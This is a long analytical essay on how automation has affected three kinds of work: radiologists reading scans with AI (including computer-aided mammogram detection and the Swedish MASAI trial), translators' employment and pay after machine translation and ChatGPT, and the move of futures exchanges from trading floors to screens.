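An average also obscures the fact that some radiologists do little except read scans. About 650 British consultants, roughly a tenth of the profession, now work mainly for teleradiology companies, which read hospitals' scans remotely. That is more than twice as many as five years earlier. These companies and similar contractors read about 28 per cent of the NHS's CT scans. Radiologists who read scans at home for a fee per scan have less other work to do if machines take over the reading, and a hospital that already sends its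 scans elsewhere could send them to a machine instead.

So far AI has saved radiologists little time. Three-quarters of British departments use it, and 58 per cent use it to help interpret images. Of those, 13 per cent said it had reduced their workload, 15 per cent said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. One radiologist told the college about having to check the AI's findings on stroke patients, often deciding they were wrong, and then having to explain this in the report. Langlotz made the same complaint in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), saying radiologists have to track down every detection and work out which are false.

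Software that drafts reports did better, with 24 per cent of the departments that use it reporting less work. But only 11 per cent of departments use it. Britain had 202 departments in 2015, and if the number is still similar, about five reported less work. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the American company Rad AI, says that its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of their reports. By September 2026, new practices that called themselves "AI-native" also claimed to make radiologists more efficient, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026).

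Departments therefore have not had the large cut in reading time that the formula assumes, so the past ten years cannot show how demand would respond to one. Most of radiology's growth since 2016 happened while the work was hardly getting cheaper, although people who argue that cheaper work creates more work often cite radiology as an example.

### Computer-aided detection

Radiologists had already used one generation of software meant to improve their reading. In the 1990s, companies developed computer-aided detection for mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to look for breast cancer. The software marked suspicious spots, and a radiologist judged them. In early trials, radiologists who used it were more accurate than those working alone.

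The Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. From 2001, Medicare paid about seven dollars more for a screening mammogram if the radiologist had used the software. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms.

Mousa describes how the software performed in ordinary use. One team analysed 430,000 screening mammograms taken from 200,000 women between 1998 and 2002 at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time, and they carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. A review of ten trials similarly found that the software led clinics to call back about ten per cent more women without detecting more cancers. When a second radiologist read every mammogram, clinics did find more cancers, and slightly fewer women were called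 back.

The clinics that adopted the software were not a random sample, so other differences from clinics without it might explain part of that result. But several other large studies had similar results. In 2018, twenty years after the software was approved, Medicare stopped paying extra for its use.

One experiment from 2004 suggests what went wrong. Twenty breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without the marks found 68 per cent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, so some specialists probably assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave the AI too little weight. In both studies, the readers had trouble telling when the machine was right, which a team of human and machine must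 be able to do to outperform its better member.

Early trials may have been a poor guide to practice because radiologists behave differently when they know they are being tested. Mousa mentions a study of 27 radiologists that found almost no relationship between their accuracy on a standard set of mammograms and their accuracy with real patients.

Computer-aided detection added to radiologists' work, because they still read every film and also had to check the software's marks. It spread because Medicare paid for it, and those payments kept it in use for years after the first disappointing results.

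### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers tested a different way of using AI in a trial called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's national screening programme. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, much as the older software had done.

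Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to screening with the AI or to the usual double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers that screening found in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. That outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

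| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. Nearly the same number of women were called back but turned out not to have cancer, 772 with the AI and 765 without.

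The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that the AI group would not have over 20 per cent more of them, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 18 per cent. Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that the trial was too small to prove a reduction (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The next rounds of screening should show how many there were of each. Many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind screening is meant to find.

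MASAI is strong evidence because it was a large randomised trial in an ordinary screening programme, unlike the early tests of computer-aided detection. However, it tested one AI system in one region and compared it with double reading, which many countries do not use. American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone, so there is no second reading for AI to replace.

The result for jobs is less reassuring than the growth in radiologists' numbers. If every reading takes the same time, a programme that needs 44 per cent fewer readings would have to screen 79 per cent more women to keep its radiologists as busy. It cannot do that, because the number of women of screening age is fixed and cheaper reading does not lead anyone to have an extra routine mammogram. Demand for screening therefore has a price elasticity close to zero, and the radiologists who used to do the second reading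 lose nearly all the saved hours of work.

AI does not seem to have harmed any radiologists, because breast radiologists are scarce. Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark now use it, mainly because they are short of staff, according to ScienceBlog. Norway, Australia and Britain are running trials. As long as there is a backlog of other scans, radiologists spend the hours AI saves on those.

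### What kept radiologists busy

Growing demand explains why radiologists have more work, and it would also have hidden the effect of a fair amount of automation. The number of complex scans in England is growing by 5.9 per cent a year, a rate that increases it by half in about seven years. That would offset a cut of a third in reading time per scan, even if faster reading led to no extra scans. Because reading is only half of the job, about three years of growth would be enough to keep the total workload from falling.

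People give several reasons why machines have taken over so little of the reading. One is that AI does worse in practice than in tests. Mousa reports that a program's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Of the programs cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. Developers often train programs on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, the cases doctors find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the scan.

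Most programs look for only one condition. Those for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 per cent of the total but cover only a minority of Americans' scans.

Law, insurance and payment rules also limit how far software can replace radiologists. The FDA clears *assistive* programs, which need a doctor to read the scan and sign the report, if they match products already on the market. *Autonomous* programs, which work without a doctor, face a much stricter test. Their makers must show that the program will reject any scan it cannot handle, because a fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Makers also need new approval if they retrain an approved program. Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

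Malpractice insurers often cover only interpretations that a doctor has reviewed, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Diagnostic mistakes already account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. A program that makes the same mistake at a hundred hospitals could cost an insurer far more than one careless radiologist.

Poor performance and legal barriers are hard to separate, because each makes the other matter more. The law allows assistive programs, and departments have installed many of them without saving much time. The rules limit the savings because they still require a doctor to read the whole scan. The MASAI trial cut reading substantially only because it did not require a second reading of every mammogram.

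Britain offers a limited comparison. The NHS does not pay a fee for each scan its own staff read and has no Medicare rule about the final reading. Radiologists there report equally small savings, so American payment rules are unlikely to be the main reason. It probably matters more that the tools of the past few years look for single findings and leave the report to the doctor.

### Where AI reads without a radiologist

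The FDA has let a few programs work without a doctor. The best known, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The patient must be an adult not already diagnosed with retinopathy, and the program needs two sharp photographs centred on a particular part of the retina. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils a picture, the program has to stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

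Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, agrees to compensate the clinic for harm caused by the program's mistakes if the clinic has followed the instructions. This shows that a company can solve the liability problem if it is confident enough in its product, though Digital Diagnostics has done so for a narrow question and for photographs that radiologists do not read.

In the Swedish and Danish programmes, AI has taken over some of radiologists' second readings of mammograms, but a radiologist still looks at every one. AuntMinnie reports that in another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, as did AI with one radiologist. The senior author, Fredrik Strand, said it was safe to say that AI can "assist and replace radiologist reads for screening mammography".

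Three American breast radiologists discussed recent developments in autonomous AI, and whether AI could relieve the shortage of radiologists, on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026).

### Whether displacement is only delayed

AI could still displace radiologists despite the employment figures, because the obstacles may not last. Programs are getting better at handling unfamiliar scans, regulators can change their rules, and manufacturers can take on the liability. Herpfer himself expects most jobs to be safe in the medium run only if AI does not make a "quantum leap" to general intelligence.

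Reading hours fall when the human time per scan falls faster than the number of scans rises. With complex scans growing by 5.9 per cent a year, AI would have to cut reading time per scan by about 5.6 per cent every year to keep the hours level. Software that drafts reports might do that for a few years. A program that hospitals trusted to read 60 per cent of scans alone would leave radiologists with 40 per cent of the reading, and at the present growth rate their workload would take about sixteen years to return to its current level.

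Some hospital managers think AI could already replace many radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which quotes him, argues that AI is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. Neither side's confidence is strong evidence, because managers want lower wage bills and radiologists want to keep their jobs.

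David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, made a narrower claim, that AI reads a scan correctly 99.97 per cent of the time if the patient is at low risk and the scan is essentially negative. *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, quotes him to show that he was not calling for replacement. His claim covers more scans than the company suggests, because most screening scans are negative. But somebody or something first has to decide which scans are negative, and accuracy on negative scans does not measure how many cancers the program misses.

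In *AI Reads First* (2026), the physician Robin Blackstone argues that radiologists want to keep the wrong part of the work. Two radiologists in Philadelphia had said that they wanted AI to do the paperwork and leave the reading to people. She replied, "Paperwork never missed a cancer. The reading did." She makes a good case for using AI in reading, but a weaker one for using it alone. She cites the MASAI trial, which reduced the number of readings but not the number of mammograms that radiologists examined. The trial supports having one radiologist read with AI instead of two without it, but it did not test AI alone.

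Official forecasts still show radiology growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 per cent more radiology jobs between 2024 and 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). The American College of Radiology expects the workforce to be about 21 per cent larger in 2055 if training places and departures stay as they are, with MRI use growing by 17 per cent and CT by 25. On those figures, today's shortage would persist without getting much worse. But growth of 25 per cent over about thirty years is less than 1 per cent a year, far below the recent rate. If the college is right about demand, even a modest yearly saving in reading time would reduce the hours of work.

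Radiologists could also lose work to other clinicians who use AI. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that hospitals will be tempted to replace radiologists with primary care doctors once the software is good enough. Clinicians other than radiologists already interpret two-thirds of the ultrasound scans that traditional Medicare pays for, though only about 3 per cent of the CT scans. Chen objects that much of an algorithm's measured accuracy comes from having an expert check its output. A general practitioner using the same program might get worse results.

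## How machine translation changed translators' work and pay

Most clients don't need a translator's name on a text, whereas Medicare will pay for a scan only if a physician reads it. Clients can therefore stop paying for a translator as soon as the machine's version is good enough for them. A tourist, a software company and a publisher have very different standards, and each new method of machine translation has satisfied clients whom the previous one did not.

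### From rules to language models

Early systems, like Georgetown's, relied on dictionaries and rules that people wrote by hand. They did best on narrow subjects. From the late 1970s, for example, a Canadian program translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns. ALPAC found that machine translations of ordinary documents needed so much correction that they saved little or no money.

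Google Translate launched in 2006 with a statistical system, according to an essay by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Statistical systems learn from millions of sentences that people have translated. To translate a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(f | e) × P(e). P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f, and P(e) is the probability that somebody would write e in English.

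The French phrase "un avocat mûr" shows how this works. Translators turn both "lawyer" and "avocado" into "avocat", so P(f | e) hardly distinguishes between them. But "a ripe avocado" is much more common in English than "a ripe lawyer", so P(e) leads the system to choose the avocado translation without needing any facts about fruit.

Statistical systems built sentences from short phrases, often clumsily. Readers could use their output to get the gist of a web page, and some agencies used it for rough drafts, but few clients would have published it.

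Neural systems, in general use from 2016, process the whole sentence and write the translation one word at a time, choosing each word based on the full original and the words already written. Their output reads smoothly, so correcting it often takes less time than translating from scratch. By 2019, according to *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019), machine translation with post-editing was the industry's de facto standard, and machines could produce usable drafts of manuals, patents and news.

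Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in text of every kind. Clients can tell the models what tone or terms to use, and the models can take account of a whole document. Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, cite research in which these models did about as well as people on non-literary texts, and studies that found weaknesses in literary expression, cultural references, specialist terms and languages with little text to learn from. The models also sometimes invent things, which readers may not notice because the writing is fluent.

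### The jobs that never appeared

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) estimates how Google Translate affected translators' jobs in the United States. It compares local areas because many other things that changed in the same years also affected national figures. The working paper, listed under Llanos-Paredes and Frey, divides the country into 695 local labour markets and uses online interest in Google Translate to measure how much people in each area used it. After Google released the app in 2010, translator employment grew more slowly in areas where use was higher. According to notes on the study published by Coconote, each one per cent increase in use reduced employment growth by 0.7 percentage points.

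Areas where people use Google Translate heavily may differ from others in ways that also affect translators. New immigrants, for instance, might increase both searches and work for interpreters. Economists deal with this by finding an *instrument*, something that affects how much people use the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs. They count only the differences in use that the instrument explains. Llanos-Paredes and Frey did this, and also ran placebo tests, which repeat the calculation where the app should have had no effect. The negative relationship between use of the app and translators' jobs remained after these checks.

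Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimated from the local results that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without widespread machine translation. This figure counts jobs that were never created, not layoffs. The United States had about 78,300 translators and interpreters in 2023, so the estimate implies that there would otherwise have been over a third more.

Official forecasters also expected more growth than occurred. Slator reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 68,200 jobs in 2016 and predicted 80,300 by 2026, a rise of 18 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for all occupations. There were 73,900 jobs in 2025. The bureau now expects growth of 2 per cent over ten years, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

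The figure of 28,000 is much less certain than the finding that translators did worse where people used the app more. Comparing cities shows only how much worse translators did in cities with heavy use than in cities with light use. To get a national total, the economists have to assume that places with little use show what would have happened if nobody had used the app. The figure is too low if machine translation reduced work everywhere, and too high if some of the work merely moved to other cities.

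Translators also work for clients far away. When a company in Boston stops ordering translations, the person who loses income may live in Denver, and a comparison of the two cities will miss the connection. The numbers are also small, with little more than a hundred translators and interpreters per area on average.

A critic quoted on the website of wxrks, a translation software company, objects that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while large companies buy most translation through long-term contracts. The objection is reasonable, though wxrks has an interest in the answer. But if searches are merely a poor measure of what businesses do, that should normally make a real effect harder to detect, not create a false one.

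The two economists found a similar pattern outside the profession. In areas that used machine translation more, fewer job advertisements asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering.

Other researchers had reached a more cheerful conclusion from job advertisements. *Not lost in translation*, a working paper from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, announced that translation apps had not reduced the number of vacancies. Its economist Layla O'Kane said that translators "aren't being replaced by AI, they're using it to get more done" (*AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, 2023). But the number of vacancies might have risen without the apps. Vacancies are also a poor measure of work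 for freelancers, who get it from agencies and clients without applying for an advertised job. The data stopped three years before ChatGPT appeared.

### Employment and pay since ChatGPT

The official count of American translators and interpreters fell by 4,400 between 2023 and 2025, and nearly all of the fall was among the self-employed. Slator gives the self-employed share in 2023 as 32 per cent, or about 25,100 people. By 2025 it was 28 per cent, or about 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at roughly 53,200. The shares are rounded and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its methods between editions, so the fall in self-employment probably matches the total less closely than these figures suggest. The pattern still fits what freelancers report.

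Median pay for employed translators and interpreters in the United States rose 30 per cent, from 46,120 dollars in May 2016 to 60,170 in May 2025, while the median for all occupations rose 38 per cent. Their median was 25 per cent above that of all occupations in 2016 and 18 per cent above it in 2025.

The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports, by contrast, that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, and that their share of American employment has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak. The two accounts of pay probably differ because the Bureau calculates its annual figure by multiplying an hourly wage by the hours in a full-time year, and many translators work part-time. Data USA, which counts 82,682 people in the occupation, puts their average salary in 2024 at 47,046 dollars.

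The effect of ChatGPT is clearest on online marketplaces for freelancers. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched translators on one such platform with similar freelancers in construction design and compared how each group's income changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. The translators took fewer jobs, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7 per cent relative to the designers'. Over the following two years, according to the Financial Times, the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half.

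These marketplaces are a small part of the trade. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they offer mostly short contracts and react unusually fast to new technology. The review also describes a study in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT appeared, so a general slump in online freelancing cannot explain what happened to translators.

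Evidence on other freelancers comes from surveys. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union, asked its members and other authors about generative AI, and published the results in the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) and elsewhere. The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) gives the income figures. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveys freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland and summarises two wider European surveys. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveys members of Quebec's professional association.

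| Survey | Translators who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | Mostly British | 36% had lost work to generative AI; 43% said it had cut their income; 77% expected future losses |
| European Language Council, 2024 | 600, of whom 83% freelance | Rates stable or higher for about 70%; less work for 35.5% |
| European Language Industry Survey, 2025 | 654 freelancers in 42 countries | 57% earned enough from freelancing; 23% considered leaving the profession |
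| Girletti and Lefer, 2024–25 | 176 in Belgium, 194 in Switzerland | 49% of Belgians and 27% of Swiss dissatisfied with their income |
| Bowker and Rodrigues, late 2025 | 175 completed the survey | 29.4% thinking of leaving because of AI; 52.8% not |

None of these surveys used a random sample. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, and those who have left the profession do not answer. In Quebec, 79 per cent of respondents had more than ten years' experience, so the survey provides little information about beginners. The European Language Council's survey is the most positive, but a rate that stayed the same through several years of inflation fell in real terms.

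### Post-editing and the time saved

Translators used machine drafts privately for years, and those who charged their usual rate per word earned the same for less time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) describes an experiment in which 300 professional translators worked with one of 13 language models or with none. Translators finished about 12 per cent faster and earned about 16 per cent more per minute for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model.

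An agency that runs the program and sends translators the draft can keep the savings by cutting their rate per word. If the rate falls by a fraction d, a translator has to work 1/(1 − d) times as fast to earn the same per hour.

| Work | Cut in the rate | Speed needed to earn the same per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian agencies, average rate per word | €0.10 to €0.06, or 40% | 1.7 times as fast |
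| Agencies for legal, financial and academic texts | About 50% | Twice as fast |
| One large agency for television subtitles | $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, or 70% | 3.3 times as fast |

The Belgian figures come from Girletti and Lefer, and the others from translators who spoke to the Financial Times. A translator may be able to work at 1.7 times the usual speed with a good draft of a simple manual, but not with a bad draft, and usually learns how good the draft is only after accepting the rate. A uniform discount also hurts the best translators most. In 1966, a small test by ALPAC suggested that post-editing slows down fast translators and speeds up slow ones.

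Translators paid by the hour do not run this risk. Most translators in Girletti and Lefer's survey thought hourly pay suited post-editing best, 59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland. But Belgian agencies paid by the word in 63 of 79 cases, usually with a further discount for sentences that resembled earlier translations. Swiss translators who post-edited for direct clients mostly charged by the hour. They charged an average of 94 Swiss francs an hour, slightly more than for revising a text.

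The technology was the same in both countries, but among translators who offered post-editing, 60 per cent of the Swiss did it for direct clients, against 16 per cent of the Belgians. The Swiss average comes from only 25 people, and wages in Switzerland are high in any case. Hourly pay stops the client from paying less for each hour of work, but the client still keeps the benefit of any time saved, because they pay for fewer hours.

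Even before neural translation existed, agencies claimed such savings by paying less for sentences that a translator's translation memory already contained. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) explains that these memories also stored translators' decisions as matched pairs of sentences, the form of data from which translation programs learn, though few translators had this use in mind. The Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, was first developed and tested on translation. Translators' work helped train the programs that compete with them, although the paper accepts that language models did not come from translation data alone.

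Some experienced translators refuse to post-edit. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that a careful post-editor has to compare the original with the machine's version. He called this "two or three times harder than pure translation work", for half the money. If post-editing takes him even slightly longer than translating, his hourly income falls by more than half. Kay had pointed out in 1980 that this work is difficult because the machine does not mark its doubtful decisions.

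Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech and whose rate per minute fell by 70 per cent, said that post-editing "loses all the parts that I love" about the work. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar change across the industry, in which clients treat the machine's text as nearly finished and reduce the translator's job to "fixing" it. The paper cites a comparison with Taylorism, the practice of splitting skilled factory work into small standard tasks that less skilled people can do under supervision.

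As experienced translators leave this market, less skilled people replace them, according to the Financial Times. Less skilled people also replaced the inventory clerks that Autor and Thompson studied, but the number of clerks grew. The newspaper has also heard that more companies now publish machine translations without any post-editing. Post-editing work may therefore last only as long as clients notice the difference between edited and unedited translations.

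Low pay for subtitlers has other causes as well. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) found that many had insecure incomes despite being highly educated, and that those with more experience did not earn much more. It also reported that the sector depends increasingly on online platforms and that translators in some countries have gained from organising. Agencies could cut these translators' rates so sharply partly because they already had little bargaining power.

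### Interpreters and literary translators

People who rely on an interpreter, often in a hospital, school or court, usually cannot wait or try again. Most American states require certification for court interpreters, so a court cannot simply switch to an app. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects more work for sign language interpreters as deaf people make more video calls. Schools, hospitals and governments account for 27 per cent of interpreting and translating jobs. If the number of interpreters has grown, the number of translators must have fallen by more than the official total for both occupations has.

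AI has also affected interpreters. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, reports that staff at the American interpreting company LanguageLine still have their jobs but complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. In China, AI programs that show translated subtitles on a screen during a talk have replaced interpreters at some small and medium-sized events. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu estimates that this has cut interpreters' orders by at least 20 per cent. Even so, 73 per cent of Chinese buyers of language services listed in-person interpreting among their main needs, and 60 per cent listed written translation, according to 樊.

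Over a third of the translators in the Society of Authors, which mainly represents people who write, illustrate and translate books, had already lost work by January 2024. Some of that was probably commercial work, since few translators can live on novels alone. Literary translators have some reason to expect to be safer, because novels depend on the qualities that language models handle worst. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said in June 2026 that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation.

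Publishers have also begun to use AI for books they would never have paid anyone to translate. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced in March 2025 that it would use AI to translate books into English when the likely readership was too small to justify a human translation, Publishers Weekly reported. This takes no orders away from translators, but Kate Deimling, who translates from French, fears that people will come to value original translation and the profession less.

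### The move into specialist work

Translators' associations usually argue that their members will move to harder and better-paid work. Eleanor Manning, then a master's student in translation and AI, wrote *Translation in the Age of AI* (2026) for the British Institute of Translation and Interpreting. She expects new kinds of job and says people will still be needed for their creativity, cultural awareness and lived experience. The 2026 European Language Industry Survey, as quoted in CIOL's *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026), is more guarded. It reports that many professionals are moving into specialised sectors or consultancy, but calls the transition "uneven".

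One of four Chinese translators interviewed for the Huxiu article, a company founder who goes by Anna, now concentrates on medical work. She can charge up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-level interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Over the same period, typical rates for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200. Her company earns 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, about twice its pandemic low but still less than before the pandemic.

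The other three have partly or wholly left translation. One checks manufacturing processes for a drug company and translates on the side, another has kept translation as a second job, and the third moved into user-experience work and interprets occasionally. All three found ways to earn a living, but the profession shrinks as its members make moves like these.

*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a market splitting in two, with cheap work under threat and excellent translators still in demand. This seems the best reading of the evidence, but it does not mean that translators at the bottom can move up. About three-quarters of the freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's survey already specialised in at least one field, most often law or medicine, yet half of the Belgian respondents were unhappy with their income. In Quebec, specialising was among the most common strategies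 for staying in work, but more respondents described themselves as generalists than named any single speciality. If many translators move into medical texts at once, rates for those will fall too.

Beginners face a harder problem because they used to learn by doing the simple work that machines now do. According to the Huxiu article, clients in China increasingly insist on years of experience, while the lowest-paid orders bring in 30 or 40 yuan per thousand characters and teach little. The share of European translators with less than two years' experience who thought their work was a viable long-term career fell from 69 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025. Of 48 Quebec translators in a position to supervise a student placement, 23 said AI had made them less willing or unwilling to do so.

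Training places are disappearing as well. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, which has one of the world's most respected translation schools, announced in 2025 that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Many people in the industry blamed AI.

### More translation and fewer paid hours

People now translate far more text than before, yet translators have less work. Translating a web page in a browser requires no translator, so even an enormous increase in such translation creates no paid work. In radiology, by contrast, cheaper reading could bring in more scans, each of which still needed a radiologist.

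The same thing has happened to part of the paid market. The Chinese shares are roughly 30 per cent of tasks for machines alone and 40 per cent for post-editors. If post-editing takes half as long as translating, people translate the remaining 30 per cent from scratch, and all tasks are the same size, translators need 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 hours for work that used to take one hour. The paid market would then have to double to keep them as busy as before. It would have to more than triple if agencies dropped post-editing and left those tasks to machines alone.

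Spending on translation has grown far more slowly. The American industry's revenue fell by about 6 per cent in real terms between 2012 and 2021. Frey describes its rise from 33.5 billion dollars to 37 billion as expansion, but consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over those nine years. These figures predate ChatGPT, and part of the revenue went to companies selling software.

Clients who are disappointed with AI could bring some work back to translators. Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators in Quebec whether this had happened to them and got mixed answers, with many unsure. Losing work was much more common.

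The gains from cheap translation have gone largely to people who could never have afforded a translator. Frey expects small businesses in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka to bid for foreign contracts that language barriers used to rule out.

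## Why trading floors closed against their members' judgement

Unlike translators, who had no vote on whether their clients used machine translation, members of a futures exchange could vote on computers, because they usually owned the exchange and elected its board. For most of the 1980s and 1990s they used their votes to keep computers out of their own part of the work. But members in London could not stop anyone from trading on a screen run from Frankfurt, and in 1998 LIFFE, the London futures exchange, lost its most important contract to Frankfurt within a few months.

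### What members thought a screen could not copy

To trade, a customer telephoned a broker, whose firm wrote out the order and sent it to a booth on the exchange floor. A clerk there wrote a second ticket and took it to a trader in the pit, or signalled the order by hand. The trader shouted the order to the other traders, and both sides of the deal recorded it on paper. Sarkar and Tozzi (1998) describe this route in *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

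The pit was a ring of steps where traders could all see and hear each other. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) draws on interviews with people who had worked at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (the Merc) and its rival, the Chicago Board of Trade. On some days 2,000 people crowded into the Merc's largest pit. Traders held their palms towards the body to bid to buy and away from it to offer to sell. They showed the quantity with upright fingers and the last digit of the price with horizontal ones. One trader said he had traded on "visceral reaction, noise, smell, look on someone's face", none of which he could use when trading on a screen.

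Daniel Hodson, LIFFE's chief executive when it lost the contract, explained in a lecture the following year, *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* (Hodson, 1999), why members thought a computer could not do what a pit did. The pit had *liquidity*, meaning customers could buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price much, because locals, who traded for themselves, were always ready to step in for a small profit. Traders could see who was buying and selling and guess what they would do next. The crowd also found the right price, because anyone who strayed from it immediately attracted someone eager to profit from the mistake.

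There was evidence for the claim about liquidity. In *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, a Bank of England working paper, Breedon and Holland (1998) reported that the gap between buying and selling prices in 1995 was about the same in London as on the rival German exchange, but the typical London trade was more than twice as large. Sarkar and Tozzi, who did not earn their living from floor trading, concluded in January 1998 that open outcry was still the better way to trade very active contracts. They doubted that screens would replace floor traders for large or complicated trades "anytime soon".

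They also reported that LIFFE charged about $1.50 to buy and then sell one contract in the pit, while the German exchange charged $0.66. The German exchange calculated that labour costs were two to three times higher in London.

### Machines that carried orders

Exchange members accepted many kinds of machines. *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* (Gorham, 2011) describes how they adopted the ticker tape after 1867 and later replaced their chalkboards with electronic displays. They let machines bring orders to the floor, confirm deals and send prices around the world, but kept the job of matching buyers with sellers for themselves because that was how brokers earned their commission.

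Some exchanges brought in computers but protected people's role in matching orders. In 1977 the New York Stock Exchange started a computer system that suggested matches for bonds, but a match did not count until brokers in the bond room had approved a printed copy. Toronto began matching share orders by computer the same year, but only for shares that few people traded. Tokyo copied Toronto's system in 1982 but had clerks match the orders by hand. Hodson compares people who expect a technology to stop at a convenient point to a First World War cavalry officer who, on first seeing a tank, said it would make wonderful gaps for the cavalry to ride through.

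Outsiders who wanted to automate the whole trade had to start their own exchanges. Eugene Grummer, a retired broker tired of what he saw as abuses on the American floors, was the first to try this with futures. He and his partners chose Bermuda for their exchange, INTEX, because they expected the big floor exchanges to delay approval in the United States. INTEX opened on 25 October 1984, traded 142 gold contracts that day and never exceeded that daily volume.

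Gorham gives several reasons for INTEX's failure. The technology was late, gold had been falling for almost five years, and INTEX had sold fewer than half of its memberships and terminals. But he thinks the biggest reason was pressure from the Chicago exchanges, which suggested to brokerage firms that they might lose their best booths on the floor if they sent trades to INTEX. Members could easily have taken the episode as proof that customers did not want screens, but eight of the first ten electronic futures and options exchanges, all opened between 1984 and 1993, succeeded.

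Leo Melamed, the Merc's long-serving leader, had criticised automated trading in *The Mechanics of a Commodity Futures Exchange* (Melamed, 1977). He told MacKenzie that he changed his mind in 1986. He had just written a science-fiction novel in which one computer ran five planets, and he was watching runners drop orders on their way to the pit. He proposed an electronic system, later called Globex, which would let people in Asia trade Chicago's contracts during the Chicago night. To get members' approval in October 1987, he and the chairman, Jack Sandner, promised them 70 per cent of Globex's profits and said it would stay closed during daytime trading unless they voted otherwise.

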